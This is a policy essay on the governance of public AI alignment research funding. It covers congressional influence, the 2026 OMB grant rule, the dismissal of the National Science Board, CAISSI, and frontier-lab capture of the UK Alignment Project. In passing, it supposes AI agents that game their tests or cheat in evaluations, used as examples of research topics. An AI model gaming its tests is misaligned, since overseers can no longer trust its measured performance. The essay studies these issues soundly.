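Rachel Kahn Best (2012) studied 53 diseases over 19 years in *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding*. Each extra $1,000 of lobbying was associated with about $25,000 more in research funding the following year. Advocates also encouraged Congress to compare spending with the number of deaths, which favoured some neglected diseases. Diseases that the public tends to blame on the patient, such as lung cancer, did worse.

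Lobbying can win support for neglected research, but mostly for people who can organise. A family affected by a rare disease knows the disease's name and can find other affected families. Nobody knows yet whom a misaligned AI agent might harm in five years, so those people are unlikely to form a group. Organised pressure for alignment research is more likely to come from researchers who want grants and nonprofits that worry about AI.

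Legislators can also favour their own states without overruling peer reviewers. In *Political Influence behind the Veil of Peer Review* (2009), Hegde compared NIH grants in different states with the membership of the congressional committees that control NIH's budget. Researchers in states with certain members of the House Appropriations Committee received about 6 to 10 percent more funding. Hegde concluded that the members had supported fields in which their own states' institutions were strong. By this estimate, politics affected $1.7 billion of the $37 billion that NIH awarded in 2002 and 2003, or nearly 5 percent.

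That is a lot of money but a small share of the total, and peer reviewers still judged the projects. The same could happen in alignment research. A senator from a state whose university has a strong mathematics department might sincerely believe in mathematical guarantees and press for them.

Earmarks bypass expert reviewers altogether. In *Do US Congressional Earmarks Increase Research Output at Universities?* (2002), Abigail Payne compared universities' earmarked funding with the number of articles they published and how often those articles were cited. Earmarks appeared to increase the number of articles but reduce the average citations per article. This is roughly what one would expect if the money pays for real work that would not have won a competition. Universities that seek earmarks differ from those that win ordinary grants, so the result is only suggestive. An earmark might still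 be reasonable for a building or a computing centre in a region with neither. But there is little reason to use one to choose an alignment project, since a legislator would be replacing noisy expert judgement with almost no expert judgement.

### Two attempts at narrow control

In 1969 Senator Mike Mansfield, the Democratic majority leader, wanted the armed forces to stop paying for so much of the country's general science. Congress adopted an amendment that barred the Defense Department from funding research without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function". Mansfield hoped civilian agencies, especially NSF, would fund the rest.

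It was reasonable for Congress to decide which part of government should support science, but its test was flawed because nobody can show that a theorem has a direct and apparent military use before somebody has found one. Although the Pentagon judged that only a small share of its projects failed the test, its managers became more cautious about what they funded. A year later, Congress relaxed the test to require only a potential military use in the defence secretary's opinion.

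NSF took over some of the work, including university materials science laboratories. The Defense Department's research agency, later named DARPA, had also funded open-ended research on artificial intelligence, but in the early 1970s it moved towards projects with definite military goals. The amendment was one cause of this shift, along with tight defence budgets and some AI projects that had disappointed their sponsors. A similar law today might limit alignment funding to faults in products already on sale. Its supporters could defend that limit as practical, but it would exclude research on failures that will appear only in stronger models.

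The other case began in 2011, when Senator Tom Coburn published a 73-page attack on NSF. He listed grants that sounded foolish, such as $80,000 to study why the same teams dominate college basketball, and wanted NSF to close its directorate for the social sciences. He also accused the agency of leaving $1.7 billion unspent. NSF replied that it had already committed the money to multiyear grants.

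In March 2013 the Senate accepted Coburn's amendment to a spending bill by voice vote, and it became law. It barred NSF from funding a political science project unless the agency's director certified that the project promoted national security or American economic interests. The political science programme cost roughly $10 million a year, out of an NSF budget of about $7 billion. NSF responded by cancelling its next round of political science grants. Congress left the restriction out of the next spending law, in January 2014.

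The saving was trivial, and the researchers who lost most were probably those early in their careers, who could not easily wait for another round. Coburn had a legitimate question about whether taxpayers should support political science at all. His amendment settled the question for one year without a hearing on the programme's results, and it required NSF's director to certify that individual studies would be useful. Such a rule would have put some alignment research at risk. The economists in the Alignment Project who study how institutions could control an AI system work close to political science, and a hostile legislator could easily make their project titles sound silly.

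### How much legislators should decide

The strongest reason to give legislators a large role is that they fund research by taxing people, most of whom will never read a scientific paper. Unlike peer reviewers, legislators who waste that money can be voted out. Even Vannevar Bush accepted that Congress should control the budget of the research foundation he proposed. A panel of alignment researchers also has no standing to decide whether a government should fund research on AI, cancer or floods.

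Legislators can also correct a mistake that experts share. In 1986 NIH adopted a policy encouraging researchers to include women in medical studies, but four years later Congress's auditors found that the agency had done little to apply it. In 1993 Congress required NIH by law to include women and minorities in its clinical research. Members did not need to know how to run a drug trial to see that treatments meant for everyone should be tested on women as well as men.

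Congress similarly decided how much to spend on breast cancer research but left the choice of projects to others. After patients complained that the government spent too little on the disease, Congress put $210 million for research into the Army's 1993 budget. The Army asked the Institute of Medicine how to spend it, and panels of scientists and patients then judged the proposals.

Short terms weaken the case for letting legislators direct this research. Members of the House face election every two years, and Congress provides most money one year at a time, so long theoretical projects cannot rely on continued funding. Congress can reduce this problem by making money available for longer. The Senate's draft spending bill would let the agency that promotes American exports keep $102 million of its 2027 money available until September 2028, and Congress could give an alignment programme the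 same freedom.

Congress has little technical expertise of its own. In 1995 it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on science since the 1970s. Its auditors and research service have since taken on some of the work, but few members have staff who could tell a sound alignment proposal from a bad one. If NSF was right, Senator Coburn's staff misread an account of multi-year grants, which is much easier to understand than a paper on interpretability. This lack of expertise is a good reason to keep legislators from choosing individual projects and research methods. It is a weaker reason to keep them from setting budgets and broad topics, because they can ask agencies and scientists for advice before they vote.

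Lobbying is harder to contain because it also affects broad decisions. Hegde's committee members, for example, did not touch any grant applications. A committee report is a particularly easy place to exert influence, since a sentence there needs no separate vote and few people outside the agency will notice it. Members who want research on AI agents could instead propose an amendment to the bill, as Foster did in June, so that their colleagues can object and voters can see who proposed it.

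## Control by the president's appointees

Congress provides the money for research, but executive agencies spend it, and the president appoints their leaders. At NSF, these appointees traditionally set policy and let career staff and outside reviewers choose grants. In August 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to have political appointees examine every competitive grant. In May 2026 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed a rule that would make this a lasting requirement.

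### From order to rule

Trump's executive order, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (White House, 2025), announced the aim of "ending offensive waste of tax dollars". It told each agency head to name a senior appointee to review calls for proposals and awards. The term "senior appointee" covers presidential appointees and non-career members of the government's senior management, among others, according to Seger's *White House Issues Executive Order on Oversight of Federal Grants* (2025). The American Association of Immunologists objected in *President Trump Issues Sweeping Executive Order Giving Political Appointees Oversight* (2025) that the order would shift authority away from scientific experts and career civil servants. A White House fact sheet described a broader review, promising "more rigorous evaluation by political appointees and subject matter experts", according to Becker's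 Hospital Review's *Trump signs order to boost federal oversight of grantmaking*.

According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *New Executive Order Reshapes Federal Grantmaking*, the order already made peer review advisory and told agencies to widen their power to end grants. But a later president could cancel an order with a signature, while to undo a regulation, OMB would have to publish a new proposal and consider public comments, which usually takes many months.

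OMB and 41 other agencies and departments published the proposed rule on May 29, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) explains that OMB's common rulebook for grants has so far been guidance, although at least 35 departments and agencies have adopted it in their own regulations. OMB wants the rulebook to bind agencies directly and future changes to apply automatically to every agency that joined the proposal. Competitive grants average about $200 billion a year, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026).

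### Who would review an award

Section 200.205 of the Office of Management and Budget's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) would add a "pre-issuance review" to the selection of competitive grants. A senior appointee, or someone the appointee designates, would check that each award fits the law, the agency's priorities and the national interest. The review's first principle is that awards must, "where applicable, demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities".

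Other principles rule out some uses of the money, including racial preferences, support for illegal immigration and anything that would "promote anti-American values". If two proposals are otherwise equal, the appointee should prefer the one from the institution with lower overheads. Research grants should go to a mix of projects, some likely to produce quick results and others that might lead to a breakthrough much later.

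Suppose reviewers rate the imaginary computer scientist's $600,000 proposal on test-gaming agents as excellent. The scientist could tell the appointee that it serves the White House's AI Action Plan, which recommends research on interpretability and control. That would probably be enough while the plan remains policy. A mathematician who wants to find out whether anyone can define honesty precisely for an AI system would struggle to show that the project serves a White House policy. The words "where applicable" would let a sympathetic appointee approve it anyway, but an unsympathetic one could just as easily reject it. Section 200.205 does not require either appointee to know anything about AI.

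Under the rule, agencies could keep using peer review as long as it remained advisory, as it already is at NSF. But appointees could no longer "routinely defer" to other people's recommendations and would have to use their own independent judgement. An appointee who approved whatever the panels ranked highest, because the panels seemed to be doing a good job, could therefore be breaking the rule.

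Appointees may not be able to exercise much independent judgement. NSF makes roughly 10,000 new awards in a normal year. Spending half an hour on each would take 5,000 hours, more than two people's full-time work, so appointees would have to hand most of the reading to designees. Voters would probably know no more about these designees than about programme officers.

### Ending a grant early

Under the existing rulebook, an agency may end an award that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". The proposed section 200.340 would let an agency end an award whenever it decides that doing so is in its own interest. The agency could judge the award against goals, priorities and the national interest "as they exist at the time of the termination", so a project could lose its funding because priorities changed after it began. Agencies would have to include this power in nearly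 all competitive grants. They could also suspend a grant for up to 90 days.

OMB points out that the government has long had the same power over its purchasing contracts. The comparison is only partly convincing. An agency that cancels an order for 500 desks after 300 have arrived still has 300 desks, but if it cancels a three-year experiment after two years, it may have nothing anyone can use.

The agency would have to send the scientist a notice briefly summarizing its reasons, and one summary could cover a whole class of grants. It would have to offer a hearing or an appeal only if it accused the scientist of breaking the grant's terms. The scientist could claim costs properly committed before the grant ended, but would have to try to cancel or reduce them. A university that had promised a young researcher three years' salary would have to explain why it had not written a contract it could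 cancel.

Some other provisions would help researchers. OMB encourages agencies to fund several years of work at a time and to ask for a statement of a few pages before a full proposal, much as the Alignment Project does. Vannevar Bush would have approved of the longer commitments, but they offer little security if the agency can end them at will.

The Alignment Project's first awards went to recipients in eight countries. An American version would also have a harder time funding talent abroad, because research awards could go to foreign institutions only if a statute expressly allowed it or a senior appointee found a compelling national interest. Foreign researchers could still work under an American recipient.

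### The administration's reasons

In its introduction to the rule, the Office of Management and Budget argues that agencies make discretionary decisions about "many billions of dollars of precious taxpayer resources" and must answer to the public for them. It adds that priorities may change because of "new direction from politically accountable leadership". This is the best part of the administration's case. Programme officers and panels of professors are not elected, and a president who wins an election after promising to change what the government funds should be able to do so within the limits Congress has set.

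The second reason is waste. OMB thinks oversight has not kept up with the enormous growth in grants since it wrote its first policies on them. Its main example from science is a 2024 report in which Republicans on the Senate commerce committee classified more than a tenth of the NSF grants they examined, worth over $2 billion, as questionable projects promoting diversity policies or "neo-Marxist perspectives". By their count, such projects rose from 0.29 percent of new grants in 2021 to 27 percent in 2024. These figures depend heavily on how the committee's staff classified each grant, and they describe the subject of the research, not whether it failed. Someone who accepted the figures could still have asked NSF to stop funding such projects without sending every grant in unrelated fields, such as physics, to an appointee.

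OMB also thinks agencies defer too much to established institutions. The executive order cited shortcomings in how agencies review grants, according to Cooley's *New Executive Order Increases Oversight of Award and Performance of Federal Grants* (2025). Under the proposed rule, a call for proposals should give newcomers a reasonable chance against repeat winners, and appointees should give more weight to rigorous, reproducible work than to an institution's prestige. Senator Kilgore made a similar complaint in the 1940s. Jonathan Butcher of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative policy organisation, told Roll Call that peer review was "deeply in need of reform".

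The evidence on peer review supports some of this. Reviewers' scores are a poor guide to which of two good proposals is better, and managers at the energy agency ARPA-E often funded projects that reviewers had scored poorly, with no clear loss of quality. But those managers were scientists and engineers who had designed the programmes themselves, so we can infer almost nothing from their record about how well a political appointee would choose. OMB offers no evidence on this either.

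### The critics' case

Many critics object that the rule would take power from Congress as well as from scientists. Senate Democrats wrote to OMB's director, Russell Vought, that it would replace Congress's role in directing spending with the president's preferences. Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, wrote that it would conflict with Congress's control of federal funding. Lawyers at Arnold & Porter doubted that OMB had the legal authority to impose all of it. *The Trump Administration's Plan To Politicize Federal Grants Would Harm American Health*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that it would also violate constitutional rights and the laws on how agencies make rules.

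Another objection is that nobody could tell why an appointee had rejected a proposal. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Should Block OMB Grantmaking Rule Permanently to Rein In Administration Abuses* warns that an official could punish a university by rejecting its application and claiming that it failed to advance the president's priorities. That test is loose enough to make this a serious risk. A dishonest peer reviewer can also hide a motive, but at least two other people usually review the same proposal.

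Medical researchers worry most about the power to stop projects midway. The president of Research!America, which campaigns for medical research, said that if the government abandoned a clinical trial, it would be unjust to the patients who had taken risks in it. OMB conceded that it could not quantify the rule's costs, according to *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026), an appeal from AIBS, a biologists' organisation.

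The administration has interrupted grants without relying on the rule. The Congressional Research Service, which works for both parties in Congress, reports that the administration has paused payments and ended awards worth billions of dollars, often because they did not match its policies. In August 2025 Congress's auditors concluded that NIH had unlawfully withheld research money. Later that month the Supreme Court temporarily let NIH's cancellations of hundreds of millions of dollars in grants stand, largely because it thought the researchers had sued in the wrong court.

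Some interruptions had nothing to do with the research. In July 2025 NSF suspended about 300 grants at the University of California, Los Angeles, after the administration accused the university of tolerating antisemitism, among other things. The suspended grants included one held by the mathematician Terence Tao. In August a federal judge ordered NSF to restore the money. An alignment researcher at the same university could have lost a grant in the same way, however useful the work was to the government.

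The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities also cites a report that the administration considered creating a committee of appointees to veto NIH grants. This is weaker evidence than the cancellations, because the committee was only a reported idea and the centre campaigns against the rule.

### Congress's block

The public sent OMB 496,769 comments on the rule in 45 days. Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit, used AI to analyse 51,000 of them and found that 94 percent opposed it. Commenters are not a fair sample of voters, and advocacy groups had organised opposition, but the response showed legislators that many of their constituents cared. Vought refused to extend the comment period, and OMB planned to finish the rule by October 1.

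In August the Senate added a ban on the rule to a temporary spending bill, which it passed 90 to 6. The House agreed on September 1 by 370 to 48 (Kovac, *House passes stopgap bill that pauses changes to federal science grant-making process*). Trump signed the bill the next day (Nonprofit Brief, *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law*, 2026). Those margins overstate the opposition to the rule, because members were also voting to keep the government open. The House had earlier passed its own version without the ban.

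Section 157 of the law bars OMB from issuing this rule, or any substantially similar one, through December 11, 2026, but does not cancel the 2025 executive order. After reading thousands of comments, NSF removed the parts of its draft grant policies that rested only on OMB's proposal, but AIBS says other agencies are still writing pieces of the rule into their own policies. In November, a coalition of universities, nonprofits, and state and local governments asked Congress to intervene.

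In early December, the block was still due to expire on the 11th. 5 Calls' *Oppose OMB's Political Attacks on Scientific Research* (2026), a campaign page updated on December 4, warned that OMB could then finish the rule. Another appeal, *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*, says that none of the proposed spending bills would extend the block. Congress must pass a spending law by the same date to avoid a shutdown, so it could still include an extension. If it does not, opponents are likely to sue as soon as OMB publishes the final rule.

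### The National Science Board and NSF's director

The administration has also changed who oversees NSF. On April 24, 2026, the Presidential Personnel Office emailed the National Science Board's members on Trump's behalf to tell them that their positions were "terminated, effective immediately". One of them, Yolanda Gil, said that all 22 had lost their seats. According to CBS News, the board had planned to meet in early May and was completing a report on the state of American science.

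The president may not have the power to remove board members before their six-year terms end. The 1950 Act lets the president remove the director early but has no such clause for the board, so dismissed members could argue that Congress meant to protect their terms. In *Wiener v. United States* (1958), the Supreme Court held that President Eisenhower could not dismiss a member of the War Claims Commission, even though the commission's statute did not mention removal.

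But the commission decided legal claims, and the Court thought Congress had wanted it to be as independent as a court. The National Science Board sets policy and approves major awards, which is much closer to ordinary executive work. In *Parsons v. United States* (1897), the Court also treated a federal prosecutor's four-year term as a maximum, not a guarantee. Since 2020 the justices have mostly favoured the president in disputes over removal. The administration therefore probably has the stronger legal case.

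Even a lawful dismissal can defeat the purpose of the staggered terms, because a president who dismisses the whole board can fill every seat at once. Congress set a third of the terms to expire every two years so that a new president would inherit a board that earlier presidents had mostly chosen.

NSF has had no Senate-confirmed director since April 2025, when the last one resigned. Trump nominated Jim O'Neill, who had been acting head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In November 2026 Bill Cassidy, the Republican chair of the Senate health committee, cancelled its vote on O'Neill, saying the nominee had failed to counter "irresponsible decisions and statements" by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. AIP's *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026), a physics newsletter, reports that the White House appeared to be standing by O'Neill, but that any vote would probably fall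 to the next Senate, which will have a Democratic majority. NSF's acting head is leaving at the end of the year.

Requiring the Senate's consent is a check on the president, but it can leave an agency with temporary leaders for a long time. An acting head who expects to leave within months is poorly placed to start a five-year alignment programme or to refuse an instruction from the White House.

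### CAISSI in 2026

The president's appointees have even more freedom at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, because no law establishes it. In April 2026 the centre hired a director, who lost the job within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, the centre's parent agency, has been acting director since. The centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems behaved, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports these facts without relying on anonymous sources.

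The centre's relationship with the White House is harder to establish. Much of what is known comes from the news site The Information, as relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Under the reported plan, three of the centre's senior officials would answer to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The table separates these accounts from the public record.

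| What happened, or reportedly happened | Basis |
|---|---|
| Two directors left, and the head of NIST took over | Public record |
| The centre stopped publishing safety reports | Public record; Congress has asked for the reason |
| Around April, the commerce secretary invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre | One unnamed senior Commerce Department official |
| The administration planned in October to move three senior officials to the White House | One unnamed White House official |
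| The centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former government officials |

The anonymous accounts are fairly consistent and come from people in different positions. But the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, so nobody has confirmed the arrangement on the record. The evidence linking the White House to the missing reports is even weaker. The reports had stopped by August, two months before news of the planned move, and the departure of two directors alone might have delayed them.

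Some people think closeness to the president would help the centre. Its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it must persuade companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars to hand over unreleased models. Officials with the president's backing might find it easier to get the models and more money. The unnamed White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made it necessary to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI.

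Bush's wartime research office is a good precedent for this. It reported directly to Roosevelt, which helped it get money and cooperation quickly. But the armed forces could see for themselves whether its radar worked, while outsiders have no comparable way to check what CAISSI reports privately about whether a model is safe. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but the public would be unlikely to find out if it had.

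The silence also hinders alignment research. If the centre found that a new model games its tests far more often than the last one and published a report, a university team could use it to choose its next experiment. In September Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and the administration has not explained how it will check that they comply.

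### How far Truman's example applies

Under OMB's rule, officials decide and scientists advise, which is the same basic arrangement Truman wanted when he vetoed the science foundation bill in 1947. The rule's argument about politically accountable leadership is close to his, and he would probably have agreed that no agency should treat a panel's recommendation as binding.

But Truman's objection was about who should run the foundation and answer for its decisions, and he did not ask for a political test of each grant. The compromise bill of 1946 put a presidential appointee in charge, as he wanted, but let the advisory board send its dissents to the president and Congress. Section 200.205 gives reviewers no such right. If an appointee rejected the ten best alignment proposals, Congress might never learn that the panel had recommended them.

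The law that Truman finally signed went further by requiring the board to approve every award. Congress has since let the board leave most awards to NSF's staff. The Trump administration has dismissed the board's members and wants political appointees to review the awards instead.

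## Capture by frontier labs

Capture happens when a public body starts to serve the firms it funds, studies or oversees instead of the public. Frontier labs have no formal power over the public bodies that fund research on their models, but those bodies may need the labs' money, models and former employees. Capture can happen without bribery or bad intentions, for example when an official avoids questions that would annoy a lab because their work depends on its next model.

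### Five channels

| Channel | What the lab gives | What it could gain | What would show capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-funding | Cash or computing credits | Research on its own problems, and little that embarrasses it | Projects critical of donors lose more often than others with the same scores |
| Access | Unreleased models, data and computing power | A veto over which experiments take place | The lab cuts off access after an unwelcome finding, and the fund drops the subject |
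| Seats on boards and panels | Expert advice | A say in decisions, and early news of other people's ideas | A member with a stake in a decision changes its outcome |
| Movement of staff | Experienced researchers, and later jobs for officials | Officials who share its outlook or hope to work there | Officials treat a former or future employer more gently than its rivals |
| Framing | Concepts, tests and research agendas | A field that studies faults the lab can fix while still selling its product | The fund turns away strong proposals because the labs do not regard their subject as important |

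Each test in the last column requires that a lab's influence changed a decision, because a fund could take a lab's money and hire its staff but still choose the same projects it would have chosen otherwise.

### Ties in the Alignment Project

OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money, enough to fund roughly 12 of its 60 projects at the average award. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also contribute, but the companies' combined total is not public. The cloud companies have a financial interest in frontier labs, since Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI and Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic.

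OpenAI says its gift does not affect selection. That is believable for the first round, because the company announced the money five months after AISI was due to finish its shortlist. A separate charity, Renaissance Philanthropy, also helps administer the grant. In a later round, officials would know which companies might pay again, and the rule that lets each partner score applications by its own criteria would matter more.

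An OpenAI board member, Zico Kolter, is one of the fund's seven advisers. Transformer mentioned the connection when the fund opened, but AISI's page on the advisers gives only Kolter's post at Carnegie Mellon University. Kolter was already an adviser about seven months before OpenAI announced its contribution, so the company did not get the seat in return for the money. Kolter's work on the board has also involved safety rather than sales, as chair of the committee that reviews the safety of new models. And since the published rules give the advisers no part in choosing projects, Kolter may never have seen an application. AISI should still list the tie, as it does another adviser's post at Google DeepMind, even though that company is not one of the fund's backers.

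The fund's published guidance has very little on conflicts of interest. AISI promised applicants that it would consider them, but did not define a conflict, commit to publishing any, or explain when a reviewer must step aside. Researchers must declare other funding for the same project, but the guidance has no equivalent rule for the partners. AISI's civil servants must also follow the government's ordinary rules on declaring interests, and the institute may have stricter procedures that it has not published.

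A number of staff have moved from the labs to AISI. The UK government advertises that the institute has recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist during the first round, had worked at both. In 2018, while at OpenAI, Irving proposed the debate method with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Debate later became prominent in AISI's research agenda, so an idea from a lab entered a public programme along with one of the people who proposed it. Governments hire specialists for their ideas, and this would be capture only if AISI had passed over better ideas to make room for debate, which nothing suggests it did.

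The fund's selection criteria may also favour the labs' view of the field. Proposals must be "actionable", and AISI asks in its guidance how the research "aligns with industry or regulatory needs". This is sensible, because a safety method protects nobody if no lab can use it. But the criteria could disadvantage a proposal to prove that a popular way of training agents can never be made safe. No company needs that result, although a regulator might.

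None of these ties shows that a company changed a decision. AISI could make such influence easier to check for by publishing anonymous scores for the 101 shortlisted proposals, with the partners' scores shown separately. Outsiders could then see whether proposals likely to embarrass a donor did worse than their other scores predicted. With so few proposals, they could detect only a large bias. A bias in AISI's first selection stage would affect far more applicants and be harder to detect.

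### Who controls access to the models

Money is probably the easiest of the labs' contributions to replace. Britain's budget for Safeguarded AI alone was more than ten times OpenAI's gift. But a government can buy an unreleased frontier model only from the lab that made it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has no legal power to make labs submit models for testing (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). It relies on voluntary agreements, which proved fragile in September 2026. Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model without submitting it to AISI, the first time this had happened (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). About two weeks later, news broke that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. An official's explanation began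 "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

The US administration reversed the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, though AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 for longer. Dacombe's *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (2026) describes the earlier arrangement as a system of patronage that relied on the companies' good grace.

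This episode is evidence that AISI depends on labs, not that a lab has captured it. The pressure came from a government, and no report suggests that Anthropic was punishing AISI for its findings. But a lab that wanted to punish AISI could have withheld a model in the same way, and AISI would have had no legal remedy.

Depending on a company for access can limit researchers even when the company behaves well. In 2020 Meta let a group of outside academics study how Facebook and Instagram affected the US presidential election. The academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over their main papers' conclusions. However, Meta's employees handled the raw data, and the academics could ask only for data that they knew existed. Michael Wagner, who observed the project as an independent rapporteur, judged the research trustworthy but the arrangement a poor model for others in his 2023 article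 *Independence by Permission*.

An alignment researcher could face the same problem. The imaginary scientist who studies test-gaming agents might get permission to examine one unreleased model and never learn that the lab had another version that cheated far more often.

### Studies of industry influence

Two studies describe how much AI research depended on companies before governments started funding alignment. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that about 70 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. Industry built 96 percent of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11 percent in 2010. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compared technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. It found that more than half of the professors with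 traceable funding at four leading computer science departments had received money from large technology companies. These figures do not show that companies changed researchers' conclusions.

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, looked for companies among the funders acknowledged in about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share of papers with company funding rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. Public and nonprofit bodies supported about half of the papers from 2018 to 2022, far more than companies did. But 12 percent of the company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of those with other funding and 2 percent of those with none. Company-funded papers also tended to cite one another.

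These counts are a minimum, because researchers do not always acknowledge their funders, and the data stop just as ChatGPT appeared. More citations could mean that companies attract attention to the work they pay for, or that they pick good researchers and give them powerful computers.

The most detailed recent study of hidden industry ties, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026), examined 295 articles on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It looked for authors who had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. It found such ties for 49 percent of the articles, but only 20 percent made a tie visible to readers. About a third of the academic editors who handled the papers also had ties, as did about 30 percent of the reviewers who had agreed to be named.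 A tenth of the authors accounted for 79 percent of the industry support, measured in years.

Industry ties also varied by subject. Research on why people share misinformation had unusually many, while research on how the platforms work had few. One would expect this pattern if companies preferred to direct attention towards their users' behaviour and away from their products. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot show what caused it. Companies may have drawn researchers towards convenient topics, or supported people who were already studying them. The study's definition of a tie is also broad, since one paper written with a company's employee four years earlier could count.

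Social media research is a useful comparison because social media companies, like AI labs, own the product and decide who may examine it. Nobody has published a similar study of alignment. One could easily start with the researchers who received the Alignment Project's 60 awards and the members of its panels, if AISI named them.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* offers some evidence on framing within AI research. It sorted 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities. The companies concentrated increasingly on alignment and on testing models before release. Only 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers dealt with high-stakes subjects such as persuasion, misinformation, or the use of AI in medicine and finance. Academics may have neglected these subjects because they followed the labs' lead, or because they lacked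 the data to study products in use, which only the companies hold.

Frontier labs already prefer alignment to other kinds of safety research, which is slightly awkward for a public alignment fund. A government that spent its whole safety budget on alignment might overlook harms that the labs would rather not discuss. But the labs' interest does not make alignment less important, and many scientists without lab funding regard misaligned AI as a serious danger.

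### Does sponsorship change findings?

The effect of industry sponsorship on research findings is much better measured in medicine than in AI. The Cochrane review *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 27 percent more likely to report that the product worked and 34 percent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

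The sponsored studies looked no worse on standard checks of scientific method, and were somewhat better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. The bias presumably entered in other ways. For example, a company can compare its drug with a weak dose of a rival's or leave a disappointing trial unpublished.

The percentages do not apply to the Alignment Project. A drug company usually sponsors a trial of its own product and may need a good result before it can sell it. The fund pools money from many sources to develop methods, and most of its projects do not evaluate a particular company's model. A closer parallel would be a lab that paid an outside firm to test its new model before release. The general lesson from medicine probably does apply there, because a reviewer who read a competent report on the model could not tell which tests the firm had decided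 not to run.

### The case for involving the labs

Labs have good arguments against being excluded completely. Their employees see new failures first and know which remedies the labs have already tried. Labs are also the ones who would have to put the research into practice, so a fund that never spoke to them could publish excellent papers that nobody used. Gnewuch and Ruas cite earlier evidence that the most influential AI research came from collaborations between universities and companies.

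OpenAI says that labs often have no lasting advantage outside work that needs frontier models. If that is right, a fund for mathematical theory could manage with very little help from the labs, but a fund for testing AI agents would need more.

Private charity would not necessarily be more independent. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the nonprofit Redwood Research, which investigated a security breach involving OpenAI's agents, relies on a $36 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving. Much of the next wave of such giving depends on AI companies going public. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that several major donors to AI safety also have much of their wealth tied up in AI. A charity whose budget rises with a lab's share price has a financial reason to want the lab to do well, even if the lab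 never tries to influence it.

The labs have a strong case on models and expertise but a much weaker one on money and control. A lab engineer can explain to a panel why an experiment would fail without voting on whether to fund it.

### Who is most exposed

Scientists are most exposed to capture through access and seats on boards. They need models to study and results to publish, and their students may want jobs at the labs. They also fill most places on expert panels. Peer review offers only limited protection if reviewers have the same ties as applicants, as some did in the social media research.

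Agencies are most exposed to capture through co-funding and the movement of staff to and from the labs. An agency with a small budget has reason to welcome a company's money and to avoid losing it. Staff movement is a particular problem under the DARPA model, because managers serve short terms and will soon need another job, and the best-paid jobs in AI are at the labs.

Political appointees can give an industry influence through the experts they choose. E&E News' *EPA advisers got oil funding for studies against car rule* describes three scientists whom the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had picked as advisers. Carmakers' lobbyists were using their research to cast doubt on the health effects of air pollution, and two of the three had received money from the American Petroleum Institute. A rule requiring advisers to be scientists would not have excluded them.

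Legislators rarely need a lab's models, but they have so little technical advice that they would struggle to notice when a company has framed a question to suit itself. Companies can also influence them through campaign money, without funding any research. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. However, legislators can require labs to provide access to their models, which scientists and agencies cannot do.

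### The Council for Tobacco Research

In 1954, as evidence grew that smoking caused lung cancer, American cigarette companies set up a research fund, later named the Council for Tobacco Research. The companies promised the public an honest investigation, and a scientific advisory board of genuine researchers judged applications. Over four decades the council gave nearly $300 million to more than a thousand scientists, many at leading universities.

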